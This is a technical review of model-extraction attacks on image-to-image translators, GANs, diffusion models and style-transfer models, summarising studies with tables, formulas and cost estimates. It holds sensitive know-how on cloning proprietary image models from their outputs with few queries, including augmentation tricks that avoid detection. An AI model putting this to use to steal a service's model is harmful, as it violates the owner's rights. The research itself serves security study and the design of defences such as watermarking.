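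Copying worked less well in one harder case. In the first version of *Stealing Image-to-Image Translation Models With a Single Query*, Spingarn Eliezer and Michaeli (2024) copied a model that predicts how unstained kidney tissue would look after chemical staining. Their surrogate placed and shaped cells plausibly, but agreement on the one test image was only 21 dB, a typical error of about 23 brightness steps.

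### Why copying takes fewer examples than the original training

One pair can be enough to copy these models, which is surprising because their owners needed large training sets. Spingarn and Michaeli explain the difference with a polynomial.

Suppose an owner fits a polynomial with $k$ adjustable coefficients to measurements of an unknown curve, each containing random error. More measurements bring the fit closer to the true curve, but no finite number makes it exact. For ordinary least squares, if the true curve is such a polynomial and the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the fit at the $N$ measured points is $\sigma^2 k/N$. With four coefficients and a variance of 1, 400 measurements leave an expected squared error of 0.01.

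An attacker who copies the fitted polynomial has a different problem, because the polynomial's answers contain no random error. Four points determine a cubic exactly, so a cubic that returns 1, 2, 5 and 16 for the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 must be $x^3 - 2x^2 + 2x + 1$. The attacker gets the owner's fitted curve, including any mistakes in it.

In image restoration, the equivalent of measurement error is detail that the input doesn't determine. Many clean photos could produce the same noisy patch, and the owner's training set contains only one of them. By contrast, a typical restoration model always returns the same output for the same patch. Ordinary image files round each pixel to one of 256 levels, but this adds a typical error of only 0.3 brightness steps.

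For each of four image-restoration models, Spingarn and Michaeli trained the same architecture on one to three images, using either the true clean images or the finished model's outputs as targets. They then measured task quality by comparing the results with the true images. The versions trained on the finished model's outputs came close to its quality and did much better than those trained on the true images.

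Phuong and Lampert had already proved a precise version of the argument for linear classifiers such as logistic regression. Their student starts with all its weights at zero and learns from the teacher's confidences by gradient descent, the standard training method, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. With $d$ input features and $n$ random examples, the student's weights become

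$$\hat w = \begin{cases} w_* & \text{if } n \ge d\\ P\,w_* & \text{if } n < d\end{cases}$$

where $w_*$ is the teacher's weights and $P$ keeps only the part of them that the examples can reveal. (In mathematical terms, $P$ projects onto the space that the examples span.) The student recovers the teacher exactly once there are as many examples as features.

Suppose the inputs have two features and the teacher's weights are 3 and 2, but the second feature is zero in every example. The second weight then never affects an answer, so a student that starts at zero ends with weights 3 and 0. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) extends the result to students that don't start at zero. A student that starts with weights 1 and 1 ends with 3 and 1, so it keeps its own starting behavior wherever the examples contain no information about the teacher's. An attacker's choice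 of queries therefore limits what the surrogate can learn, however long it trains.

Spingarn and Michaeli restate the theorem for the simplest kind of image translator, a single linear filter. Each output pixel is a weighted sum of the input pixels in a small window around it, and the same weights apply at every position. A window of $w \times h$ pixels has $wh$ unknown weights, and an image of $n \times m$ pixels has $nm$ output pixels, each of which provides one equation. The theorem guarantees that training on a single image will almost surely recover the filter exactly if

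$$wh \le nm$$

The image only has to be as large as the window. A filter with a 50 by 50 window has 2,500 weights, and a 512 by 512 image provides 262,144 equations. "Almost surely" excludes special cases such as a blank image, where the equations repeat one another.

Real image translators aren't linear, and many have more weights than a single image has pixels, so counting equations can't prove that one image is enough to copy them. Spingarn and Michaeli call their theory preliminary, and most of their evidence comes from experiments.

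### How one image can contain thousands of examples

The filter does the same thing at every position and uses only nearby pixels. Many real translators do too, at least roughly. An output pixel's receptive field is the area of the input that can affect it. If a network applies the same function to every patch of that size, each patch in the image is a separate training example.

In many modern networks, every input pixel can in principle affect every output pixel, which would leave only one example per image. Spingarn and Michaeli measured how far this effect reaches in practice by slightly changing the center pixel of an input, recording how much each output pixel changed, and averaging the results over many noisy photos. In the denoising models they tested, the effect was concentrated in an area no larger than about 50 by 50 pixels, even in several models with attention, a mechanism that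 can connect distant parts of an image. A 512 by 512 image contains $463^2$, or about 214,000, overlapping patches of that size. Neighboring patches share most of their pixels, and only 100 patches fit in the image without overlapping, so the image provides far fewer than 214,000 independent examples.

To isolate the effect of the receptive field, Spingarn and Michaeli copied networks with random weights. Such a network performs no useful task, so a surrogate can't succeed by learning the task in some other way. They varied one property at a time:

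- They increased the victim's receptive field from 7 by 7 to 61 by 61 pixels by adding layers, and agreement fell steadily. The surrogate's own receptive field was 54 by 54, so it couldn't see everything that the largest victims used, which may explain part of the drop.
- They kept the receptive field at 31 by 31 and gave the victim more parameters. Agreement fell only slightly, so the extra parameters that came with the added layers can't account for most of the first result.
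- They kept the receptive field at 31 by 31 and used larger example images. Agreement rose.

Denoising models in actual use followed the same pattern. In the next table, each surrogate had the victim's architecture and was trained on one noisy photo and the victim's output for it. The scores, in dB, measure how closely the surrogate's outputs matched the victim's on other photos. Spingarn and Michaeli count a score above 34.15 dB as a success, which corresponds to a typical error below 5 brightness steps.

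| Denoising model | 128 × 128 example | 320 × 480 example | 512 × 512 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnCNN | 33.11 | 36.54 | 42.80 |
| SwinIR | 34.36 | 36.24 | 43.11 |
| Restormer | 35.55 | 37.01 | 46.42 |
| SCUNet | 34.19 | 36.87 | 38.51 |
| SCUNet-G (adversarial training) | 29.54 | 34.87 | 36.98 |
| *Overlapping 50 × 50 patches* | *6,241* | *116,801* | *214,369* |

Training took between 4 and 23 minutes on one graphics card. Single-example copies of super-resolution models also mostly succeeded.

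Spingarn and Michaeli describe the effect of using a different architecture for the surrogate as typically marginal, but their results vary more than that suggests. A SwinIR surrogate trained to copy a Restormer denoiser reached 35.88 dB, compared with 38.05 dB for a Restormer surrogate. When the victim was SwinIR, a surrogate using DnCNN, an older and simpler network, reached only 31.87 dB, compared with 38.97 dB for a SwinIR surrogate, so its typical pixel error was more than twice as large.

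The content of the example also matters, as the theory predicts. Spingarn and Michaeli tried to copy SCUNet using a single photo as the example, and succeeded with 63 of the 68 photos they tested. Photos with varied, unrepetitive detail worked best. A nearly all blue-gray picture of an airplane among clouds gave a copy that failed on other colors. A plain image with added noise gave a copy that worked well on that image but badly on most others.

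Noise-to-image GANs don't offer the same shortcut. Each latent code affects the whole picture, so one returned image is one example of how the generator turns a code into an image. That helps explain why attackers use tens of thousands of images to copy one. Translators that reshape large parts of a picture, such as a face, may also be harder to copy from patches, though Spingarn and Michaeli didn't test any.

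### When one example is not enough

A single pair can only show how the victim behaves on similar inputs. In the denoising table, every photo had the same amount of noise. Spingarn and Michaeli repeated the test with noise that varied from photo to photo, a setting they call blind restoration. With a 512 by 512 example, agreement fell by 3 to 12 dB, and only three of the five denoisers still passed the 34.15 dB mark. The surrogate may learn to handle the one noise level in its training pair, while the victim treats other levels differently.

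Real photographic damage varies even more, and a single small example failed in every test on it. More examples helped, but not always enough. For one victim model, a version of Restormer that removes motion blur, agreement rose from 22.35 dB with one 128 by 128 example to 24.56 dB with ten, 28.31 dB with twenty and 31.59 dB with about a thousand, still below the threshold for success.

Victims with adversarial training, meaning training against a discriminator, are also harder to copy. Spingarn and Michaeli trained two models to predict a stain for cell nuclei from an image with a different stain. One learned from squared error alone. The other used the Pix2Pix method. They copied each from a single 512 by 512 example, with these results in dB:

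| Victim's training | Surrogate to victim | Victim to true image | Surrogate to true image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 34.56 | 26.15 | 24.58 |
| Pix2Pix | 28.56 | 25.13 | 23.86 |

The 6 dB difference in agreement means that the typical error was twice as large for the Pix2Pix victim.

Spingarn and Michaeli's explanation is that adversarial training makes a model less smooth, so a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. Suppose a blurry patch could show either grass or gravel. A model trained on squared error returns a soft average of the two, and does much the same for every similar patch. A model that has to return a sharp texture returns either grass or gravel, and tiny differences in the input determine which. An attacker needs more examples to learn where such a model switches between the two.

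A theorem in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (2023) supports the first part of this explanation. It concerns a model's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. For any restoration model $f$ that always gives the same output for the same input, when the damage to the image can't be fully undone,

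$$\text{Lip}(f) \ge \frac{m_1}{\sqrt{W}} - m_2$$

Here $W$ measures the distance between the distribution of restored images paired with their damaged inputs and the distribution of true images paired with theirs. The constants $m_1$ and $m_2$ are positive. As the restored images become more realistic, $W$ approaches zero and the smallest possible Lipschitz constant grows without limit.

Spingarn and Michaeli believe that this lack of smoothness makes the victims hard to copy, but they did not test this directly. Their training method could also contribute. The surrogate minimizes squared error, so it will tend to return a blurry average where one example doesn't show which texture the victim would produce. They tried other losses and found that squared error worked best. A larger example also helped. The surrogate of SCUNet-G, the denoiser with adversarial training, improved from 29.54 dB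 to 36.98 dB as the example grew from 128 by 128 to 512 by 512 pixels.

The Pix2Pix surrogate agreed less with its victim than the squared-error model's surrogate did, but it didn't lose more task quality. Measured against the true stained images, its PSNR was 1.27 dB below its victim's, while the other surrogate's was 1.57 dB below. However, PSNR penalizes blur only lightly, so these figures may not reflect a loss of the sharp detail that adversarial training is meant to provide.

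## How is a noise-to-image GAN copied, and how close is the copy?

In 2021, Hu and Pang made the first systematic attempt to copy noise-to-image GANs. Researchers had trained such copies before, but for other purposes. *LOGAN* (2017) describes training a GAN on a victim model's images and using this local copy to help infer which photos the owner had trained on. Hu and Pang instead studied how good the copy itself was. Their victim models are small and old by current standards, and most of the images are only 64 by 64 pixels, but they measured in some detail where a copy falls short.

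### Eight copies of four generators

Hu and Pang trained the victims themselves, using two designs from 2018. PGGAN learns to generate tiny images first, then larger ones. SNGAN limits how abruptly the discriminator's output can change, which makes training more stable. Hu and Pang trained one victim of each design on about 203,000 celebrity faces and another on about 126,000 photos of churches.

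They collected 50,000 images from each victim. They then trained a new PGGAN and a new SNGAN on those images as if they were real photos, mostly with the settings that the designs' creators suggest. The table gives the resulting FIDs.

| Photos | Victim | Surrogate | Victim to real photos | Surrogate to victim | Surrogate to real photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | PGGAN | PGGAN | 3.40 | 1.02 | 4.93 |
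| Faces | PGGAN | SNGAN | 3.40 | 4.49 | 9.29 |
| Faces | SNGAN | PGGAN | 7.60 | 1.39 | 9.57 |
| Faces | SNGAN | SNGAN | 7.60 | 5.34 | 17.32 |
| Churches | PGGAN | PGGAN | 5.88 | 1.68 | 8.28 |
| Churches | PGGAN | SNGAN | 5.88 | 6.11 | 14.05 |
| Churches | SNGAN | PGGAN | 12.72 | 2.21 | 14.56 |
| Churches | SNGAN | SNGAN | 12.72 | 8.76 | 30.04 |

Every surrogate did the task worse than its victim. But in all eight cases, the surrogate came closer to its victim than a GAN of the same design had come to the real photos, even though the surrogate trained on fewer than half as many images. This supports Hu and Pang's argument that a generator is easier to imitate than the process behind real photos.

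Using a good design for the surrogate mattered more than using the victim's design. The PGGAN surrogates all came within 2.21 of their victims, while no SNGAN surrogate came closer than 4.49. The SNGAN surrogates matched the PGGAN victims more closely than the SNGAN victims. Since an SNGAN could in principle reproduce another SNGAN exactly, they were probably limited by training rather than capacity. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's design therefore loses little by picking the strongest design available.

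Hu and Pang call their best agreement score, an FID of 1.02, a "perfect" extraction, which overstates the result. Two batches of images from the same generator differ slightly, so even an exact copy would score a little above 0. The FID between two batches from the victim would have shown how much of the 1.02 is due to chance. Hu and Pang instead compare it with 2.65, the FID of a leading GAN of the time against real bedroom photos. That score comes from another dataset and measures task quality rather than agreement.

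The SNGAN copy of the SNGAN church model did worst. Its agreement with the victim was 8.76, and its FID from the real photos was 30.04, more than twice the victim's 12.72. Given that agreement and the victim's FID, the triangle inequality allows the copy's FID from the photos to be as high as $(\sqrt{8.76}+\sqrt{12.72})^2 \approx 42.6$.

Hu and Pang also considered an attacker who doesn't know which latent codes the victim expects. They had trained the PGGAN face model on codes drawn from a normal distribution. When they queried it with numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1 instead, the PGGAN surrogate scored 0.98 against the victim and 4.85 against real photos, almost the same as before. This is probably because PGGAN's standard design rescales every code to the same length, so only the code's direction matters. With 512 numbers in each code, the two methods produce almost the same spread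 of directions. For generators without that rescaling step, the attacker's choice of distribution might matter more.

### Why more queries stop helping

Increasing the number of queries from 50,000 to 90,000 lowered the FID between the face model's PGGAN surrogate and real photos only from 4.93 to 4.44. Queries return the victim's images, which differ from real photos, so even unlimited queries could at best reveal the victim's distribution exactly. A surrogate that matched this distribution would have the same FID as the victim, 3.40.

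Hu and Pang illustrate this with points on a plane. They trained a GAN on real data that formed 25 small round clusters, and counted a generated point as good if it lay within four standard deviations of a cluster's center, as 99.97% of real points would. Of the first 5,000 points from the GAN, 94.36% were good, compared with 94.15% of 50,000. Ten times as many queries therefore produced about ten times as many bad points, roughly 2,900 instead of 280. The attacker cannot tell from the samples alone which points are bad.

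Real photos can provide information that the victim's images lack. In their preprint, Hu and Pang gave the attacker some of the victim's training photos of faces, added them to the 50,000 generated images, and continued training the surrogate. The FIDs below are computed against the real photos, so they measure task quality.

| Training images | Total | PGGAN surrogate | SNGAN surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
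| 50,000 generated | 50,000 | 4.93 | 9.29 |
| 70,000 generated | 70,000 | 4.65 | 8.38 |
| 50,000 generated, 10% of the real photos | about 70,300 | 4.54 | 8.16 |
| 90,000 generated | 90,000 | 4.44 | 7.38 |
| 50,000 generated, 20% of the real photos | about 90,500 | 4.15 | 7.02 |
| 50,000 generated, 30% of the real photos | about 110,800 | 3.78 | 6.59 |

With 30% of the real photos, the PGGAN surrogate reached 3.78, close to the victim's 3.40. Hu and Pang contrast this with the 4.44 from 90,000 queries, but the 30% run used about 20,000 more images. When the total number of images was equal, real photos consistently beat generated ones, but by a smaller margin of 0.11 to 0.36. The SNGAN surrogate was still improving steadily with more queries, from 9.29 to 7.38, so the leveling off applies mainly to a surrogate that is already close to its victim.

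The comparison lacks a GAN trained only on the 60,780 photos that make up the 30%, so it is unclear how much the victim's images still contributed. An attacker with that many of the owner's photos might not need the victim at all.

Real photos helped most when the copy was poor to begin with. The SNGAN copy of the SNGAN face model improved from 17.32 to 11.04 with 10% of the photos and to 7.89 with 30%, close to the victim's 7.60.

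An attacker who also has the victim's discriminator can filter out some of the bad images. For a given generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D(x) = \frac{p_r(x)}{p_r(x)+p_g(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D(x)}{1-D(x)} = \frac{p_r(x)}{p_g(x)}$$

where $p_r(x)$ is how likely image $x$ is among real photos and $p_g(x)$ how likely it is among the generator's images. A score of 0.8 means that such an image is four times as likely among real photos, and a score of 0.5 means that it is equally likely in both. Real discriminators are less exact, so Hu and Pang first adjusted the scores using 10% of the training photos.

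The filter starts from a real photo and repeatedly draws a new image from the victim. A new image with a higher ratio than the current one replaces it, and one with a ratio a quarter as high replaces it with a probability of one quarter. After a fixed number of draws, the filter keeps the current image, unless that is still the real photo. This uses many queries for each image kept. On the 25 clusters, the filter raised the share of good points only from 94.15% to 95.64%. On faces and churches, it improved the surrogates' task quality, especially when the victim was the weaker SNGAN. But it can't supply a kind of picture that the victim never produces.

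### How common types of picture crowd out rare ones

To see what the surrogates were getting wrong, Hu and Pang sorted the face photos into 30 groups of similar images, using the Inception features that FID also uses. They measured the share of the real photos, the victim's images and the surrogate's images that fell into each group. Groups that were large among the real photos tended to be larger in the victim's output and larger still in the surrogate's, while small groups tended to shrink at each step.

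They summed up the differences with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two lists of shares $p$ and $q$ with average $m = (p+q)/2$, it is

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical. If there are only two types of picture and the rarer one falls from 10% to 5%, the divergence is about 0.0046, using natural logarithms. The next table lists divergences multiplied by 1,000, so this one would appear as 4.6.

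The table also includes the sum of the two steps to help show whether the surrogate's errors are related to the victim's. If someone walks 3 kilometers east and then 4 kilometers north, the squared distances add up: $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$. If the second leg also leads partly east, the walker ends up more than 5 kilometers away. The Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves like a squared distance, so if the surrogate's errors were unrelated to the victim's, its divergence from the real photos would be roughly the sum of the two steps.

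| Photos | Victim | Surrogate | Real photos to victim | Victim to surrogate | Sum | Real photos to surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | PGGAN | PGGAN | 4.14 | 1.83 | 5.97 | 9.10 |
| Faces | PGGAN | SNGAN | 4.14 | 5.88 | 10.02 | 15.95 |
| Faces | SNGAN | PGGAN | 16.36 | 1.60 | 17.96 | 18.56 |
| Faces | SNGAN | SNGAN | 16.36 | 8.90 | 25.26 | 34.12 |
| Churches | PGGAN | PGGAN | 14.78 | 2.32 | 17.10 | 19.14 |

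In all five cases the measured divergence is larger than the sum, though only slightly for the PGGAN copy of the SNGAN face model. The surrogates inherited the victim's errors and tended to err further in the same direction. The FIDs show the same pattern in seven of the eight pairs.

One plausible cause is that a discriminator rarely sees examples of a rare type, so the generator is penalized little for making too few of them. If this reduces a type from 2% of the photos to 1.5% of the victim's images, the surrogate trains on images with the smaller share and may reduce it further. Hu and Pang didn't test this explanation.

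Both steps of this shrinkage lower the surrogate's task quality, but only the second counts against its agreement with the victim.

Copying a generator is one round of a process that other researchers have repeated many times, training each new model on the previous one's output. They call the resulting decline model collapse, and rare cases tend to disappear first. Chance alone can cause such losses. If a batch of images happens to contain no example of a very rare kind of picture, the surrogate can't learn that kind from the batch, and a copy of the surrogate can't bring it back. But the training itself must have caused most of the shifts between Hu and Pang's groups. With an average of about 1,700 images per group, random variation between two batches of 50,000 would produce a divergence of only about 0.15 on the table's scale.

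With only 30 groups, the test can't show whether a surrogate has lost a feature that appears in one face out of 10,000, such as an unusual hat.

Real photos counteract the distortion somewhat. When Hu and Pang added some to the PGGAN copies' training data, the divergence from the real data fell from 9.10 to 8.21 for faces and from 19.14 to 16.95 for churches. Adding the discriminator's filter as well lowered the divergence further for faces, to 7.53, but raised it for churches, to 18.65.

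Chang and Lu ran into a similar problem when they compressed BigGAN, which left out some of the variety within certain animal categories, so they added real photos to the student's training. This improved the student's average FID within a category from 89.9 to 79.1, compared with 55.6 for BigGAN. FID within a category reveals missing variety better than one FID for all animals. Increasing the number of BigGAN images per category to 4,000 brought no significant improvement. The student's ten worst categories included the chambered nautilus, the triceratops and the trilobite, most of which look little like other animals.

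### The copy as a starting point for another model

The owner of a copied generator can retrain it, which query access alone doesn't allow. Agreement and task quality don't measure the value of this ability, so Hu and Pang tested it separately.

Hu and Pang's victim was the StyleGAN bedroom generator whose FID of 2.65 they had used as a benchmark. It generates images of 256 by 256 pixels. A PGGAN surrogate trained on 50,000 of the victim's images reached an FID of 4.12 against the victim and 6.97 against the real bedroom photos. They then continued training this surrogate on photos of other rooms and compared it with a PGGAN that started from random weights.

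| New task | Training photos | FID from random weights | FID from the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchens | 50,000 | 8.83 | 7.59 |
| Classrooms | about 168,000 | 20.34 | 16.47 |

The model trained from random weights was a fair baseline, since the PGGAN paper had reported almost the same score for classrooms, 20.36. The copy helped even though the attacker had plenty of classroom photos. It also matched StyleGAN less closely than any PGGAN surrogate in the main experiments matched its target, as far as FIDs from different kinds of images can be compared, and it still helped.

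The test doesn't show that the attacker needed StyleGAN for this. The bedroom photos are a public research collection, so an attacker could train a PGGAN on 50,000 of them and start from that instead, which might help just as much with classrooms. A better test would compare four starting points: random weights, a GAN trained on public bedroom photos, the copy, and the victim's own weights. Comparing the copy with the public-photo GAN would show what the theft added, and comparing it with the victim's weights would show what the copy failed to capture.

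### Copies of diffusion models

Much of the later work on copied generators is about recognizing copies, as in Hu and Pang (2025), *Ownership Infringement Detection for Generative Adversarial Networks Against Model Stealing*. Hu (2023), in *Privacy Attacks and Protection in Generative Models*, made copies of copies for the same purpose. One study of this kind also measured copies of diffusion models, a newer type of generator.

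A diffusion model starts from an image of pure noise and removes a little noise at a time until a picture remains. The owner trains it by adding noise to photos and having a network estimate the added noise, which requires no discriminator. An unconditional diffusion model takes no text prompt, so an outsider can copy it the same way as a noise-to-image GAN, by collecting its pictures and training a new model on them. *Data Forensics in Diffusion Models* (2023) describes such a copy as a step toward finding out which images were in the victim's training set.

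Shoji and Nakamura (2025), in *Model Extraction Attack and Its Countermeasure for Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, trained victims on 16,000 photos each, at 128 by 128 pixels. They then trained a surrogate of the same type on 16,000 of each victim's images, with these FIDs:

| Photos | Victim to real photos | Surrogate to victim | Surrogate to real photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 21.14 | 20.48 | 51.32 |
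| Fruit | 13.60 | 8.71 | 38.22 |
| Churches | 21.38 | 25.88 | 64.35 |

Shoji and Nakamura consider the agreement close enough to demonstrate a real risk and say that the surrogate's faces look almost as good as the victim's, but the scores are less impressive. The face surrogate was about as far from its victim as the victim was from real faces, and the church surrogate was further away. Hu and Pang's GANs always learned more easily from generated images than from real ones, but here that is clearly true only for fruit. The surrogates' distances from the real photos are again greater than the surrogate-to-victim and victim-to-real distances combined, so these copies too seem to exaggerate their victims' errors.

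These results don't show that diffusion models resist copying. The victims were weak because they were trained on so few photos, and the small image sets probably also inflated the FIDs. Using more images from the victim kept improving the copies. For faces, agreement improved from 22.77 with 8,000 images to 20.48 with 16,000 and 16.53 with 32,000, with no sign of leveling off.

Shoji and Nakamura's experiments also contain some evidence that rare types can survive copying. For a detection method, they added 500 out-of-place pictures, such as fruit among faces, to a victim's 16,000 training photos. The odd pictures then made up about 2% to 5% of the victims' output. Given noisy versions of the odd pictures, the surrogates recognizably restored more than 94% of those showing fruit or faces. For churches, which vary more, the figures were 68% and 88%. The experiment didn't measure how often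 the surrogates made odd pictures on their own, so a surrogate that can restore them may still produce them less often than its victim does. Shoji and Nakamura have since developed the detection method further in *Defense against Model Extraction Attacks on Diffusion Models by Embedding Inheritable Watermarks* (2026).

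## How is a style-transfer model copied from its input and output images?

Szyller and colleagues copied style-transfer models by training surrogates on photos paired with the victim models' styled versions of them. They published the attack in 2021 and revised the study in 2023. Watermarking researchers had already trained surrogates of image-processing models to test whether the watermarks survived, but Szyller and colleagues were the first to study the copying itself.

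### Monet landscapes and anime portraits

Szyller and colleagues copied two kinds of style-transfer model. One makes a landscape photo look like a Monet painting, and the other turns a selfie into an anime portrait, as the public website Selfie2Anime does. They didn't attack the site itself because its terms of service restrict scraping and reverse engineering. Instead, they trained their own victim model using the architecture and training data that the site's creators had disclosed.

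The Monet victim was a CycleGAN, and the anime victim was UGATIT, a similar model with an added attention module that picks out the main features of an image. The surrogates were Pix2Pix models, trained without any Monet paintings or anime drawings.

Szyller and colleagues kept three collections of photos apart, so that neither model had trained on the benchmark photos:

| | Photo to Monet | Selfie to anime |
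|---|---|---|
| Victim's training photos | 6,287 landscapes | 3,400 selfies |
| Attacker's queries | 14,034 landscapes and city views | 162,770 celebrity photos |
| Benchmark photos | 4,319 landscapes | 13,233 faces |

After training, they ran both models on the benchmark photos and calculated three FIDs, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Victim to real style | Surrogate to victim | Surrogate to real style |
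|---|---|---|---|
| Photo to Monet | 49.59 | 15.38 | 53.99 |
| Selfie to anime | 56.06 | 19.67 | 69.42 |

The Monet surrogate did the task nearly as well as its victim. The gap of 4.40 is larger than the variation between runs, which was about 1, but it is only 9% of the victim's score. Szyller and colleagues describe the anime models as similar too, but there the surrogate's score was 24% worse, a gap of 13.36 with a variation of 2 to 2.5. (They also tested on 100 selfies from the victim's own collection, where the surrogate did much worse, but FID is unreliable on so few images.)

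The published tables don't include a score for the untouched photos against the paintings, so it is hard to say how good these scores are. If plain landscape photos scored 150, both Monet models would have removed most of the difference between the photos and Monet's paintings, and a gap of 4.40 between the models would be minor. If the photos scored 60, the surrogate would have achieved only a little over half of the victim's improvement.

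The surrogate's and victim's pictures show the same 4,319 landscapes, while Monet painted other scenes, so the low agreement score of 15.38 comes partly from shared subjects rather than shared style. But using the same inputs also gives the score a clear reference point, since a surrogate that reproduced all the victim's pictures would have an FID of exactly 0.

The surrogate's outputs had an FID of 15.38 from the victim's, and the victim's had an FID of 49.59 from real Monets. The triangle inequality, applied to the square roots of these scores, shows only that the surrogate's FID from real Monets was between about 10 and 120. The measured value was 53.99, much better than the worst case.

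### The same style or the same picture

Szyller and colleagues define success as the copy giving approximately the same output as the original model for the same input. FID doesn't test this. For some selfies, both models produced a convincing anime face, but the faces had different features.

Spingarn and Michaeli criticize the attack for settling for a similar style instead of replicating the victim precisely. They also say that it needs the full set of queries to work well and gets much worse with a quarter of them. They are right that it gets much worse with a quarter, but the tests with fewer queries show that the claim that it needs the full set is too strong for style transfer.

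### How many queries the attack needs

Szyller and colleagues repeated the attack with random samples of 25%, 50% and 75% of the queries, five times each. The Monet surrogate stopped improving at 75%, or about 10,500 queries. They suggest that this was enough because Monet's style is consistent across his paintings. The anime surrogate stopped improving at 50%, or about 81,000 queries. Anime faces vary more, but the celebrity photos were repetitive.

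Below those levels, quality dropped quickly. With half the queries, the Monet surrogate's FID from real paintings rose from 53.99 to 71.42. With a quarter, the anime surrogate's FID from real anime faces rose from 69.42 to 91.42.

An attacker with too few queries can try to compensate with data augmentation, which creates extra training pairs by altering those already collected. For example, mirroring both a photo and its Monet version gives a new pair without another query. The victim model might not return exactly that mirrored Monet for the mirrored photo, but its output would probably be close. The service can't detect these alterations because they happen on the attacker's own computer, whereas specially designed queries can form a pattern that reveals the attack.

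The next table shows the effect on surrogates trained with too few queries. The scores are FIDs measured against the real style, using the benchmark photos.

| Alteration | Monet, 50% of queries | Anime, 25% of queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.42 | 91.42 |
| Mirroring | 68.56 | 86.82 |
| Rotating by 5 degrees | 67.13 | 89.59 |
| Cropping to a random part | 71.42 | 109.20 |
| Raising the contrast by 20% | 71.44 | 91.42 |

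The best alteration recovered only a fifth to a quarter of the performance lost by using fewer queries, and the gains were not much larger than the variation between runs. Cropping made the anime surrogate much worse, perhaps because a fragment of a face lacks the context needed to redraw it. Neither mirroring nor rotation helped once the attacker had enough queries.

Szyller and colleagues estimated the cost from OpenAI's January 2023 price of $0.016 for generating a 256 by 256 image. At that price, copying the Monet model with 10,000 queries would cost about $160, and copying the anime model with 80,000 would cost about $1,250. They call these estimates an upper bound because the price was for a larger and more powerful model. However, at $0.09 per image, the highest price that Mi and colleagues found, the costs would be $900 and $7,200.

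### Why some of the victim's answers are bad training data

The attacker's photos usually differ from the victim's training photos. Mi and colleagues call this domain shift and argue that it fundamentally limits how well this kind of attack works. Their main example is a CycleGAN that turns horses into zebras. Its training photos mostly show horses outdoors. The attacker's 2,623 horse pictures come from a public collection that also includes sculptures and paintings. The victim can't turn some of these into proper zebras, but the surrogate still trains on the failed outputs as if they were correct.

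Mi and colleagues call such pairs noise, which is true for task quality because a botched zebra is a poor example of a zebra. But the pairs are accurate training data if the goal is agreement with the original model, since a faithful copy should botch the same sculpture in the same way. They can still lower agreement on ordinary horse photos if erratic outputs for unusual pictures make up much of the surrogate's training data.

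Mi and colleagues tested their surrogates on the victim's own test photos, which differ from the attacker's pictures. A surrogate could therefore do badly either because it trained on the victim's failures or because the test photos were unfamiliar. The experiments don't separate these causes, but one way to do so would be to remove the failed zebras by hand and train again.

Testing a copy on unfamiliar photos doesn't always lower its agreement with the original model by much. Spingarn and Michaeli copied a super-resolution model from one example and tested the copy on a different photo collection. Agreement was between 34.18 and 37.0 dB, compared with 36.12 to 38.18 dB when the example and test photos came from the same collection. Sharpening an edge depends mainly on nearby pixels, which look much alike in most photos. Putting stripes on a horse requires finding the horse, so a change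 in the type of photo probably matters more for that task.

Mi and colleagues try to reduce the effects of domain shift by changing the surrogate's training in two ways.

### Giving fine detail more weight

The first change adds a penalty for errors in fine detail. GANs usually reproduce the broad shapes and colors of an image well but make larger errors in fine textures and edges. Mi and colleagues separate the two with a wavelet transform, which splits an image into one coarse version and three sets of details.

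The simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, works on blocks of two by two pixels. For each block it records the average brightness and three differences: left against right, top against bottom, and one diagonal against the other. Suppose the edge of a zebra stripe runs down the middle of a block, so the victim's left pixels have a brightness of 200 and its right pixels 40. If all four of the surrogate's pixels are gray at 120, its average is the same as the victim's. But half the difference between left and right is 80 for the victim and 0 for the surrogate, so the missing edge shows up in the differences.

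The penalty is

$$L_w^p = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\big\lVert \Psi_p^H(F_A(x)) - \Psi_p^H(F_V(x)) \big\rVert_1$$

Here $x$ is one of the attacker's photos, $F_A(x)$ is the surrogate's picture and $F_V(x)$ is the victim's. $\Psi_p^H$ keeps the three sets of details and drops the coarse version. The attacker applies the transform $p$ times. Mi and colleagues use $p = 2$, which also captures somewhat larger details. The bars $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ add up the absolute differences, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages the result over the attacker's photos.

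Training then minimizes

$$L = L_o + \alpha L_w^p$$

where $L_o$ is the surrogate's ordinary loss and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new penalty. For style transfer, Mi and colleagues raise $\alpha$ gradually to 0.15 so that the penalty doesn't disrupt the rest of the training.

The missing stripe would also increase Pix2Pix's own pixel penalty, but that penalty weights errors in overall brightness and detail equally. The wavelet penalty gives more weight to errors in detail.

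Mi and colleagues say that the penalty also makes the surrogate simpler and so less likely to fit noise. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because it penalizes any difference from the victim's details. If the victim covers a sculpture in meaningless speckles, copying the speckles lowers the surrogate's penalty. The penalty directly encourages agreement with the victim, so any protection against domain shift must be a side effect.

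### Looking for a flat minimum

The second change is sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, a general training method that Mi and colleagues adapted to GANs. Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss. SAM looks for weights whose loss stays low even after a small change to them. It minimizes

$$\Big[\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon) - L(w)\Big] + L(w)$$

where $w$ is the surrogate's weights, $L(w)$ their loss and $\epsilon$ a small change to them. The number $\rho$ limits the size of the change. The part in brackets is the sharpness, meaning how much the loss can rise within that limit. The two $L(w)$ terms cancel, so SAM in effect minimizes the worst loss in the neighborhood.

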